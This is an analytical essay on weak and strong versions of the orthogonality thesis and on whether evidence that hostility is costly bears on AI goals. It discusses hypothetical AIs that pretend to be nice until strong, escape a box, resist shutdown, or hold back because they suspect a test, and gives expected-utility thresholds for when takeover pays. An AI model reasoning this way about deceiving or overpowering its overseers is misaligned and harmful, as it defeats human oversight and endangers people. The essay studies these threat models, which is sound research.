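# Weak and Strong Versions of the Orthogonality Thesis, and Which of Them Evidence for Cooperation Threatens

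## What the orthogonality thesis claims in its weak and strong versions

In its usual short form, the orthogonality thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A machine far more intelligent than any human could, for example, care only about the number of paperclips in the universe. Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) named the thesis, and writers who think advanced AI could be dangerous have relied on it since. Some of their critics reply that hostile agents tend to end up with less than agents who trade and keep their word, because victims fight back and bystanders take precautions. A very intelligent agent would see this, the critics argue, so intelligence and hostility cannot vary as freely as the thesis suggests. If hostility is usually a losing strategy, does that tell us anything about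 what intelligent machines will want?

Whether evidence for cooperation threatens the orthogonality thesis depends on which version the critic means. Writers use the name for claims about which minds could exist, how difficult they are to create, which ones people will build, and whether a mind's goals last. A finding about how much agents lose by fighting might refute one of these claims without affecting another.

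### Final goals and a thin notion of intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only to achieve a final goal. For a commuter who runs for a train only to get to work on time, catching the train is an instrumental goal. The thesis concerns only final goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that instrumental goals differ because agents with very different final goals often need the same means.

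Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include good judgement about which ends are worth having. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday, to which he is wholly indifferent. Parfit thought such a man irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be a superb planner and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. He treats moral knowledge the same way. Even if some moral truths motivate every fully rational being who grasps them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to grasp them and still plan better than anyone.

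In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, defends the thin definition on practical grounds. He argues that a machine able to build a shell of solar collectors around a star is just as powerful whether or not philosophers agree to call it intelligent or its ends reasonable. That seems right if the worry is what the machine will do. The thin definition also makes the thesis easier to defend than many people expect. Someone who believes that wisdom brings benevolence can agree with Bostrom so far, because Bostrom is not talking about wisdom.

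### Which minds could exist

Bostrom introduces his thesis by asking the reader to picture the space of all possible minds. Human minds form a small cluster in it, so even Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, who seem like opposites to us, are close together. Outside the cluster, he says, there could be a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. He states the thesis formally: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He explains that this means almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal".

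Bostrom explains several of the qualifications in his statement of the thesis. A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory to hold complicated motivations. A motivation may also have to be connected to an agent's decision processes to count as the agent's own, which takes computing power and perhaps some intelligence. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will probably not stay intelligent for long. The most important qualification, given in a footnote, is that the thesis is about logical possibility. It does not follow that anyone would find it practically easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or a humane one, even if they knew how to build the intelligence.

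None of these constraints rules out the case that worries people, which is a highly intelligent planner with a harmful goal. The thesis also does not depend on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, although it fits well with that view. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without holding those beliefs.

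In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out a more careful version. He wrote in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis "taken literally, is false", because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, as when an agent wants above all to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals so complicated that the agent would spend all its resources storing or consulting them. His restricted thesis is that agents of high intelligence can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is of feasible complexity and does not intrinsically refer to the agent's intelligence. He explicitly limits this to which states are possible, and makes no claim about goals and intelligence varying freely over time.

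Armstrong's argument starts from idealised agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a reward-seeker with unlimited computing power. Such an agent would pursue whatever reward signal its maker gave it, but no one could ever build it. Armstrong therefore supposes that an agent of this kind, with some goal G, sets out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would bring G about. With limitless intelligence, it would find the most effective design available, and that design would be the efficient real-world agent with goal G that the thesis requires. On this account, anyone who denies the thesis must hold that for some G even this designer would fail, as would a rich and highly motivated human society with a million years to spend on the problem.

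This is a strong reply to the claim that intelligent machines with bad goals are impossible, but it relies on a loose definition of having a goal. Armstrong counts an agent as having a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By that test, a machine that makes paperclips under any circumstances has the goal of making paperclips, even if it makes them only because something else pays it to. The argument also doesn't address how often G would occur. Armstrong grants that the first advanced AIs will come from a specific team using specific methods, which will probably aim for a narrow range of possible goals. He also grants that, for designers, his thesis is mainly a warning against relying on intelligence to produce good goals. *General purpose intelligence*, the draft he posted online, has a similarly modest aim, which is to make people who assume that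 a smart machine will be moral argue for that assumption.

Armstrong defends what he regards as a still weaker claim about the AIs humans could build, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on their possible final goals. He names two ways of denying it. "Incompleteness" is the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence humans build could have. "Convergence" is the much bolder claim that every superintelligence humans design would end up with one of a small set of goals. He finds Convergence very unlikely and concedes that his arguments are weaker against Incompleteness.

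### Whether an odd goal costs anything extra

The terms "weak" and "strong" come mainly from Yudkowsky. His weak form, which is close to Bostrom's thesis, is that since a mind can work out how to make paperclips, an agent could exist that makes them because it wants them. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own nature, and that it faces no difficulty beyond working out how to make paperclips.

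He offers a test. Suppose powerful aliens offered humanity a fortune for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a given plan would produce, or searching for plans that produce a great many. They would remember to eat in the meantime, and to do whatever scientific research promised more paperclips later. Now compare an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. If the strong version is true, that agent can be at least as good at making them as an equally able agent that does it for the money. For a goal that scores outcomes by some function U, one can write the claim as

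best score on U by an agent that wants U ≥ best score on U by a comparable agent that pursues U for pay.

Impossible goals are not counterexamples to the thesis, because an agent hired to pursue them would fail too. No one could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, for example. The thesis also doesn't require every design to suit every goal. A computable variant of AIXI can care only about its own sensory input, but this is consistent with the claim that at least one suitable design exists.

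Yudkowsky describes two ways the strong version could be false. First, an agent might be able to keep wanting paperclips only if it had a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless they are, and that blind spot might also make it worse at planning. Second, agents might have special difficulty ensuring that they and their successors kept pursuing any goal other than kindness to all sentient life. He intends the strong version as a claim about the world, and he refuses to make it true by defining it to exclude such difficulties.

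That leaves open how large a disadvantage would refute it. In the comments beneath Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an earlier home of the same article, Yudkowsky proposed a threshold: the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could think 95% as efficiently as any rival with equal resources and had about equal technology. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which any gap must shrink to nothing as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high even if the standard dropped to 50%. One possibility he considered was that systems which simply want to reproduce and extend their own influence have a built-in advantage. He also roughly estimated the effect of a small handicap. If two projects race, their productivity varies at random by about a factor of two, and one of them carries a 5% penalty, the handicapped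 project still wins about 48% of the time. So the strong version could be strictly false even though the practical difference is slight, at least in a single contest. Christiano added that the disadvantage grows over a longer race, as the luck averages out.

### What intelligent agents are likely to want

None of the claims so far is a forecast. Yudkowsky says explicitly that his thesis has no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build an AI that makes paperclips or a kind one. Yet people regularly draw forecasts from it, and they confuse three readings. The most cautious is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligent machine will not necessarily be friendly. A bolder reading adds that we should not expect a strong relation between intelligence and goals in practice, and that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The boldest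 is that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, or nearly so, and that we learn nothing about what an agent wants from how intelligent it is.

The thesis's name encourages the strongest reading, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Bostrom's own wording has encouraged it too. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes a later summary of his in which intelligence and final goals are "independent variables", although the explanation that follows returns to which goals "could" be combined with which levels of intelligence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the thesis to be an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It objects that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This point about how minds have arisen so far deserves weight and bears on which minds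 we should expect, but it is not an objection to the claim that a different sort of mind could exist.

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes, but the two could still be correlated among the minds that people actually build. Latitude and longitude are also perpendicular, and every pairing of them is a place on the globe. Yet Italy's towns run from north-west to south-east, so a town's latitude is a fair guide to its longitude.

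Bostrom also writes that it would be easier to create an AI that counts sand grains than one with human-like values. That may be true, but it goes well beyond the orthogonality thesis and needs its own evidence.

Independence between intelligence and goals also does not by itself make disaster probable. Suppose a training method gave 95 in every 100 systems a real concern for human welfare, at every level of capability. Knowing how intelligent a system was would not help us predict its goals, but its goals would probably be good. To conclude that disaster is probable, one needs a further claim about the training method, namely that it spreads goals widely over an enormous space in which few goals are compatible with human welfare.

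The word "strong" also varies in meaning, so "strong orthogonality is false" can deny three different claims. Yudkowsky uses "strong" for "no added difficulty", while other writers use it for a claim about what we should expect to find. For example, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post of April 2026, grants that a genius paperclip maximiser exists among the possible minds, but disputes that realistic training, competition and self-modification would leave a powerful agent with some arbitrary, trivial goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) define the strong thesis as the claim that almost any pair of intelligence level and goal is compatible in every environment, and the weak thesis as the claim that each such pair is compatible in some environment. They say their counterexamples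 apply only to the strong thesis.

There is a real connection between two of these senses, and it helps to explain the confusion. Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, reads "no added difficulty" as a statement about the length of computer programs: the code for an agent with intelligence i and goal g is about as long as the code for the intelligence plus the code for the goal, plus a constant. In symbols,

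L(i, g) ≈ L(i) + L(g) + c.

Theorists who want a neutral starting assumption about unknown programs commonly give a program of length L a weight of 2^(−L), so that each further bit of code halves the weight. When lengths add, weights multiply:

2^(−L(i, g)) ≈ 2^(−c) × 2^(−L(i)) × 2^(−L(g)).

A product of separate factors means statistical independence, so under that assumption Yudkowsky's strong version does imply independence, though Taylor thinks the strong version is false. But developers do not choose programs at random. They train systems on human writing and reward them for particular conduct, and the neutral weights cannot be used to predict the result.

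### Four claims and what would count against each

To compare the claims, let i be a level of intelligence, g a final goal, and "the process" whatever made the agent, such as evolution or a particular training method.

| Claim | What it amounts to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim (weak version) | For almost any i and g, there exists a possible agent with intelligence i and final goal g. | A proof or a well-supported law that no highly intelligent agent could have goals of some large class. |
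| Strong version | Wanting g adds no difficulty beyond that of working out how to achieve g. | Agents that want g do reliably worse at achieving it than equally able agents that pursue it for pay. |
| Likelihood claim | Some estimate of P(g given i and the process). In the extreme form, this equals P(g given the process) at every i. | Against an estimate: the process yields g much more or much less often than predicted. Against the extreme form: the share of agents with g changes as i rises under the same process. |
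| Stability claim | An intelligent agent that can change its own goals tends to keep the ones it has, whatever they are. | Capable agents with that power often give up the goals they started with. |

The possibility claim is by far the hardest to refute. It requires only that at least one such agent could exist, so a thousand friendly superintelligences in a row would not disprove it. For the same reason, it gives very little help in predicting whether the next one will be friendly.

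Likelihood claims are the ones that ordinary evidence can support or undermine. They must always specify the process that produces an agent's values, because there is no definite probability without it. A reader's comment on the 2026 post *Beliefs Are Chosen to Serve Goals* frames the question much as the table does, as the probability of a set of values given the conditions of environment and development.

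The usual argument for goal stability is a thought experiment from Yudkowsky. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he judges the pill by his current wishes, and he does not now wish to become a murderer. A paperclip maximiser would refuse a pill that made it benevolent for the same reason. Bostrom accepts the general argument but lists exceptions, including cases in which others can see an agent's goals and respond to them.

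Some disputes presented as being about one of these claims are actually about another. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists the findings that would count against its own position, including capable models that keep their literal training targets while their picture of the world changes, and self-modifying systems that protect whatever goals they inherited. These are tests of whether an agent's goals are stable. An agent could pass all of them and still have the kind of handicap that would refute Yudkowsky's strong version.

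### From possible goals to dangerous machines

People often conflate orthogonality with another premise of the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. This thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Armstrong's similar list includes the ability to cooperate with other agents of similar power, though he adds that an AI would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose.

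The instrumental convergence thesis could be false even if every version of orthogonality were true, because agents with many different final goals might share few interesting means to them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats the two theses as separate premises for that reason. It also reports that Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but does not count the pursuit of power among them.

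The two premises together do not establish the conclusion. The possibility claim is that a superintelligent machine could have a final goal that does not include human beings. Instrumental convergence implies that a machine with such a goal would often have a reason to gather resources and remove threats, and people are both a resource and a threat. The conclusion also requires that developers are likely to produce such a machine without noticing its goal, and that the machine is in a position where taking what it wants works better than the alternatives.

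*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) concedes that the possibility of building something is no reason to expect that anyone will build it. A separate argument has to show which goals training tends to produce. That argument might appeal to reward misspecification, in which developers reward something slightly different from what they want, or to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations.

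How much these mechanisms prove is in dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) accepts that both will occur to some degree and that some cases will escape detection, partly because a system that meant to disempower people would be unlikely to reveal it. But it also argues that more capable systems better understand what people mean by their instructions, and that wide experience reduces the scope for misgeneralisation, much as it does in humans. This is a reassuring likelihood claim. It may be too hopeful, since a system can understand what people want and not care. Still, the possibility claim does not refute it, because the possibility claim is true whether such failures are common or extremely rare.

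The critics' evidence about the cost of conflict belongs to the last step of the argument, the one about the machine's position. Hostility here means conduct that takes from, disables or destroys other agents against their interests. The word describes what an agent does and leaves its motives open. Evidence that hostility is costly is evidence about the payoffs of actions in given situations. It shows that, for an agent with goal g in situation s,

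expected achievement of g by hostile action < expected achievement of g by peaceful action.

The comparison has no answer until both g and s are specified. Suppose a machine wants paperclips and depends on a mine for its steel. If it robs the mine, it gets 100 tonnes, and the owners never deal with it again. If it trades, it gets 30 tonnes a year, or 300 tonnes over ten years. Over that period robbery is a mistake, and it would be the same mistake for a machine that wanted the steel for hospitals. But if the machine could seize the mine and run it alone at 50 tonnes a year, it would get 500 tonnes over ten years, more than it would get by trading.

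## The view that costly hostility tells us about behaviour and not about goals

In the mine example, robbery was a mistake whatever the machine wanted the steel for. The simplest reply to the critics extends this to any agent that plans well. Such an agent will cooperate if cooperation gets it more of what it wants, whether that is paperclips or healthy children. On this view, evidence that hostility gets agents less of what they want helps us predict how intelligent agents will behave, but we can infer almost nothing from it about their goals.

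### Cooperation as a means to any end

At the end of *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom accepts that people might be able to arrange matters so that a machine calculates the most decimals of pi by promoting human welfare. But if the machine later expected to calculate more decimals by destroying the human species, he writes, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". Its final goal would be the same, and only its estimate of the best means would have changed. He therefore thinks it dangerous to rely on instrumental reasons to keep a potentially very powerful system well behaved.

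Yudkowsky's Arbital article applies the idea to everyday conduct. The strategies it lists for a paperclip maximiser include "Do science research (for now)" and "Pretend to be nice (for now)". If doing research or acting nice would lead to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent agent could work that out at least as well as its critics. Yudkowsky therefore argues that anyone who expects the agent to be a poor scientist because it lacks curiosity is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. The same reasoning applies to anyone who expects it to be a poor partner because it lacks kindness.

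The same reasoning can support optimism. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that wants paperclips, needs zinc to make them, and gives human welfare no weight. Humans own the zinc. The machine first chooses whether to buy it or steal it. If it steals, the humans decide whether to take the zinc back and punish the machine, perhaps by capping its electricity. The machine prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. The humans will punish a theft if they lose less by doing so than by putting up with it. In that case, the machine foresees the punishment and buys the zinc.

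If the humans would lose more by punishing the theft than by allowing it, they will allow it, and the same machine will steal. Its goal and intelligence are the same in both cases. Thompson extends the model to machines too strong for humans to punish, which competition or long-term dealings may still restrain. He never needs to assume that the machine cares about anyone.

*What Would Power Seeking Misaligned AGI Actually Do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on game theory and evolutionary biology to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that a misaligned machine would probably cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, and is quite unlikely to subjugate or eradicate them. Even if this forecast is correct, it can't count against the possibility claim, because the argument assumes that a very capable machine could have goals that conflict with ours. Thompson's result can't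 count against it either, because he starts by assuming that an intelligent agent could be indifferent to people.

The people who worry most about superintelligence don't usually expect it to hate anyone. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that the issue is indifference, and that an indifferent machine would avoid alarming people for as long as they could still shut it down. Bostrom calls what might follow a treacherous turn. The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* explains that a weak AI may seem to have people's interests at heart because it gains by coordinating and trading with them, but that it may have better options than cooperating once it is strong enough to take what it wants by force.

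Some sceptics about AI risk accept this much. One of them, writing on Econlib in 2016, agreed that a misaligned AI would give no sign of its real values until it was nearly certain of victory, but disputed another step in the argument for danger, about how quickly AIs might gain capability.

### When attack pays

Stephen Omohundro made an early case for what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, pointed out that this is less alarming for an AI that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI is less likely to win, so it also has less motive to fight. He argued that its choice depends on whether it expects more utility from cooperation or from aggression, given that aggression could succeed or fail.

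Anna Salamon presented the idea in a talk on joint work that she described as mostly Shulman's. Salamon, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, asks the audience to imagine a young AI stuck in a box. It thinks it has an 80% chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20% chance that its makers will catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates, it gets a smaller reward. It will try to escape only if

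0.8 × U(universe) + 0.2 × U(shutdown) > U(reward).

If we score the universe as 1 and shutdown as 0, the AI will stay in the box for any reward it values at more than 0.8.

A simple version with resources in place of rewards makes the role of the goal easier to see. Suppose an agent that cooperates ends up with a share s = 0.4 of all the resources in dispute. If it attacks, it wins with probability p, but the fighting destroys a fraction c = 0.2 of everything, so the winner gets 0.8 and the loser gets nothing. Suppose also that each unit of resources is worth the same to the agent, k, however much it already has. It attacks when

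p × k × (1 − c) > k × s.

The k cancels, which leaves p > s / (1 − c). With these numbers, the agent attacks if its chance of winning is above 0.4 / 0.8, or 50%.

One such agent might turn its resources into paperclips and another into decimals of pi, and their thresholds would be the same. Doubling the resources needed to make each paperclip would halve k without changing the threshold. The threshold does depend on how much a war would destroy. If it would destroy half of everything, the agent needs an 80% chance of winning, and if it would destroy 60%, even certain victory is no better than cooperating. A critic who shows that wars are more destructive than we thought has therefore shown that a range of agents will be more peaceful, but not that their goals are any kinder.

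The quantity s is the share the agent expects if it keeps cooperating, and it can fall. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, considers two AIs that could each take over if they prepared for long enough. The longer one of them waits, the more likely the other is to move first, so it may attack even when its chances are slim because it expects them to get worse. In the example above, if the agent expects a rival's success to cut its own share from 0.4 to 0.2, the threshold drops from 50% to 25%. Sotala adds that an AI might defect without trying to take over the world, perhaps only to gain enough autonomy to survive other AIs' attempts to do so.

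This weakens the picture of an AI that behaves perfectly until victory is assured. Some indifferent agents would probably attack early, and quite a few might in a world of many hurried rivals. Those agents would be no more malicious than the ones that wait, but they would have worse prospects.

### What a peaceful record reveals

The argument so far goes from an agent's situation to its conduct. People who see an AI cooperate and want to know whether it cares about them have to reason from its conduct to its goals.

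Suppose the AI is equally likely to be caring or indifferent. A caring agent has human welfare among its final goals, and we'll assume for now that it always cooperates. An indifferent agent cooperates with probability q, which depends on how often attack would pay. If we see the AI cooperate, Bayes' rule gives

P(caring | cooperates) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × q) = 1 / (1 + q).

The more an agent stands to lose from hostility, the less we can learn about its goals from its cooperation. If attack is hopeless, an indifferent agent might cooperate 99% of the time, so seeing an AI cooperate raises the probability that it is caring from 50% to only about 50.3%. If attack is usually advantageous, so that an indifferent agent would cooperate only 5% of the time, the same cooperation raises the probability to about 95%.

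The cost of hostility is a rival explanation of why AIs cooperate. It is therefore not a second reason, alongside the cooperation itself, for thinking that AIs mean well, although it is natural to read the critics' evidence that way. Similarly, a shopkeeper learns little about a customer's honesty if the customer didn't steal while a policeman was standing next to him.

To combine the two calculations, suppose an observer doesn't know how strong the AI is and treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then q equals the attack threshold. If fighting destroys 20% of everything, the threshold is 0.5, and seeing the AI cooperate raises the probability that it is caring from 50% to about 67%. If fighting destroys half, that probability rises only to about 56%, and if fighting destroys 60%, the observer learns nothing and the probability stays at 50%.

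A long peaceful record may add little evidence that an agent cares, because the occasions are unlikely to be independent tests. If they were independent, and an indifferent agent had a 1% chance of attacking on each, a hundred peaceful occasions would raise the probability that the agent cares to about 73%. But an indifferent agent that correctly judges an attack hopeless on Monday will judge it hopeless on Tuesday too if its position hasn't changed. Where that is the main reason for its good conduct, a hundred days under the same guard provide little more evidence than one.

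We would learn more by watching an agent that believed it would gain by attacking. That is hard to arrange safely, and the agent may suspect a test. Suppose it thinks it would have a 90% chance of winning if an apparent opportunity were real, but sees only a 50% chance that it is real and expects to lose everything if it isn't. Its overall chance of winning is 45%, just below the 50% threshold for attacking, so it cooperates, and observers may believe it turned down a 90% chance.

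The assumption that caring agents always cooperate needs defence too. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) gets this result by including obedience or human safety in an aligned agent's core objective. Resistance violates that objective, so the agent accepts shutdown even when the humans are making a mistake. An agent that cared about people without valuing obedience might resist a mistaken shutdown for their sake. Suppose a caring agent would therefore cooperate only 90% of the time, while an indifferent one, seeing no chance of resisting successfully, would cooperate 99% of the time. Observing cooperation would then lower the probability that the agent cares from 50% to about 48%.

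Resistance doesn't prove ill will either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that an agent that hates no one may still resist intervention because interruption would interfere with its task. The paper adds that an absence of hostility doesn't show that an agent will accept legitimate correction. People deciding whether to trust a system need to find out separately whether it will.

This argument concerns only what we can infer about an agent that already exists. It doesn't show that goals are unknowable or that the cost of hostility can never bear on them. If that cost affects which agents get built or survive, it might change the prior odds that an agent has particular goals, but that is a separate argument.

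### Goals that move the threshold

The content of the goal dropped out of the attack calculation because every unit of resources was worth the same to the agent. Many goals aren't like that, which is a fair objection to saying that the costs of hostility reveal *nothing* about goals. If u(r) is the value an agent places on having a share r of the resources, and having none is worth zero, it attacks when

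p × u(1 − c) > u(s).

The table keeps s = 0.4 and c = 0.2 and varies only the goal.

| What the agent wants | Value of a share r | Attacks if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | r | 50% |
| More paperclips, each worth less than the last | √r | 71% |
| A fixed number of paperclips that takes 0.3 of the resources | Full value at 0.3 or more | Never attacks |
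| One huge project that takes half the resources | Nothing below 0.5, full value from there | 0% |
| Paperclips and the defeat of humanity | r, plus 0.8 for winning a war | 25% |
| Paperclips, with some dislike of attacking people | r, minus 0.2 for attacking, win or lose | 75% |

Three of these agents want only paperclips, yet one attacks once its chance of winning passes 50%, another waits until 71%, and the third never attacks. If an agent doesn't attack when its chance of winning is 60%, we can rule out that it values every additional paperclip equally, without limit, but not that it values each additional one less than the last. So we may be able to learn from an agent's behaviour how strongly it wants more of something, but not what that thing is.

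Salamon gives a more extreme comparison, using AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the AI prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of everything. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, it prefers the 10% chance. She suggests that an AI with a still larger maximum might, like the first, be quite averse to risking a fight. It might stake everything on a tiny chance that strange physics would give it access to vastly more resources, and a larger share of the universe would not make it proportionally better at running physics experiments.

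Shulman suggested that if we can't build AIs that are reliably safe, we might at least build ones that we could satisfy with few resources, and commit ourselves credibly to narrowing the gap between what they would get from cooperation and from successful aggression. Salamon thought the approach worth investigating but would not want to count on it, because the AI has to believe that humans will keep their promise and will still be able to. If the reward would satisfy the AI as fully as victory would, it compares its chance of winning with the chance that we deliver, and a strong enough AI will prefer to fight.

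Satisfying an AI may also be harder than it sounds. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to count them again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside, the agent has no reason to stop. Suppose its peaceful share makes it 99.9% sure of success, and all the resources left after a war would make it 99.99% sure. If losing would leave it with nothing of value, attacking is worthwhile only if its chance of victory is above about 99.91%, so a modest risk of defeat would restrain it. Without that risk, it would have a reason to attack even though its goal is limited.

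The last two rows of the table challenge the view more directly, because there the agent's attitude to people affects the threshold. If an agent keeps the peace when it has a 40% chance of winning, it is not the one that would enjoy defeating humanity. This is evidence about a goal, and it is somewhat reassuring. But it doesn't tell us whether the agent is kind or indifferent, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky are worried about indifference.

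An agent could also be averse to attacking without caring about the people an attack would affect. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* discusses agents with an intrinsic aversion to seeking power, and concludes that, if the aversion can be arbitrarily strong, we can't be certain that any given agent will seek power even when its other aims favour doing so. Suppose we add a paperclip maximiser with an overriding aversion to attack to the earlier example, and start with equal odds on all three agents. If the AI cooperates where an ordinary indifferent agent would do so only 5% of the time, the probability that it is caring is about 49%, and the averse agent is equally likely. So even in the most revealing situation, cooperation can leave us unsure of the AI's final goal, though for many practical purposes that may not matter, provided the aversion lasts.

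Small preferences can matter a great deal once an AI is very powerful. A comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity below one in a billion. If sparing people takes so few resources, even a slight preference for them to live or die would outweigh the incidental gains from taking what they have. An AI that places a billionth of its total value on human survival would give up the trillionth, while one that places no value on it would have no reason to.

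## Whether costly hostility defeats the claim that most goals lead to harm

The instrumental convergence thesis is the most natural target for evidence that conflict harms the aggressor. If taking other people's resources usually backfires, then intelligent agents with many different goals may decide against it, and a paperclip maximiser might be no more dangerous than a well-run company. This argument is compatible with everything Bostrom says about which minds are possible.

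A forum post, *Down with the Old orthogonality thesis, up with the New*, puts the view most clearly. It defines orthogonality as the claim that an intelligent agent's goals could be morally bad. It attributes to Bostrom a separate claim, that some instrumental goals are immoral, and calls this the "evil universe thesis". The post says that experiments have undermined the evil universe thesis, but concedes that orthogonality could still be true. Even in a "good universe", where evil is never useful, there could be intelligent agents with evil goals that "have not yet converged on instrumental ones". The post infers that in such a universe we should speed up AI development, to shorten the period in which a machine can do permanent damage because it isn't yet clever enough to know better.

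The advice to hurry looks risky, because an agent that gives up hostile plans when they aren't worthwhile still has the same final goal. If that goal is terrible, greater intelligence would make the agent safe only if hostile plans never became worthwhile as it grew more capable.

The post is more careful about the burden of proof. Showing that no instrumental goal is harmful would require examining all of them, which nobody can do, so the post asks the other side for a single harmful example that survives testing. It takes Bostrom's example to be the hoarding of scarce resources and reports that this example did not survive testing.

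### A tournament for hoarders and turn-takers

*The Prices of Autonomy in Resource Division* tested this by running tournaments between AI players in games about dividing scarce resources. According to the post, a turn-taking strategy clearly won, and hoarding strategies backfired against advanced turn-takers. The post says people had never used the winning strategy because nobody had invented it and it is too complicated to carry out without a computer.

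The post gives no scores and doesn't list the strategies that competed. The missing list matters because a strategy's success depends on its opponents. Hoarding might do badly against players who know how to punish it but very well against others. The post says the software is public and invites Bostrom, or anyone else who believes in a better hoarding strategy, to describe one so that it can compete.

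*MAD Chairs* (Santos-Lang and Homan, 2025) analyses a similar kind of turn-taking mathematically. The game is a version of musical chairs with more players than chairs. Everyone picks a chair at the same time, and a player wins the round only if nobody else picks the same chair. With five players and four chairs, at most three players can win, because at least two must pick the same chair. The game repeats indefinitely, and the players keep track of who has won at whose expense.

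Players can use these accounts to follow either of two customs. Under the "caste" strategy, the players who have gained most from others get the safe chairs, so the same people lose every time. Under turn-taking, the safe chairs go to the players whom the others owe most. The winners of one round then owe more in the next, so the ranking keeps changing. In the five-player game, everyone wins about 60% of the time under turn-taking.

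Santos-Lang and Homan prove that if these were the only two strategies, and players switched whenever switching would improve their total future results, every caste player would end up effectively taking turns. Their argument starts with the lowest-ranked caste player, who does worse than average as long as the others carry on as they are, and who would do better if everybody took turns. That player has a reason to want the whole society to change, but less clearly a reason to change first, since Santos-Lang and Homan also argue that a player gains nothing by abandoning the caste system alone. They avoid this problem in the proof by assuming that the other players would follow.

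They also find a strategy that beats turn-taking in small groups. Suppose there are m chairs and n players, and m of the players form a coalition and secretly divide the chairs among themselves. The outsiders keep colliding with coalition members, so each member wins (2m − n)/m of the rounds. With five players and four chairs, members win 75% of the time, compared with 60% for turn-takers, and the excluded player never wins. With six players, members and turn-takers both win 50% of the time. With seven, three outsiders spoil three of the four chairs, so members win only 25% of the time, while turn-takers win about 43%.

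If players can sit out a round they expect to lose, turn-taking's win rate rises to m/n, or 80% in the five-player game. Turn-taking then beats the coalition whenever there are more players than chairs, because the inequality m/n > (2m − n)/m reduces to (n − m)² > 0.

This argument for sharing depends on the excluded players' ability to retaliate. In this game, the weakest player can ruin any chair for the strongest by sitting in it. The "MAD" in the title stands for mutually assured destruction, and Santos-Lang and Homan defend the assumption by saying that no fortification can be expected to prevent retribution forever. If the four coalition members could lock the fifth player out of the room, they would win every round.

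A reader who replied to the post makes much the same objection to the tournament. The reader argues that if the players were all alike, the tournament tells us little about a world in which agents differ enormously. Someone born smart, strong and Pharaoh of Egypt would probably do better by hoarding, no matter what coalition of turn-takers opposed him. He would hoard "not out of malice, but out of rational calculation", and the strongest AI might do the same.

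The reply correctly identifies what the tournament leaves out, but its example of the pharaoh is less one-sided than it looks. A pharaoh needed soldiers and tax collectors who were willing to obey him, and an AI that depends on people to run power stations has a similar weakness. The relevant comparison is between an agent's strength and the combined strength of everyone who might oppose it, including those whose work it needs.

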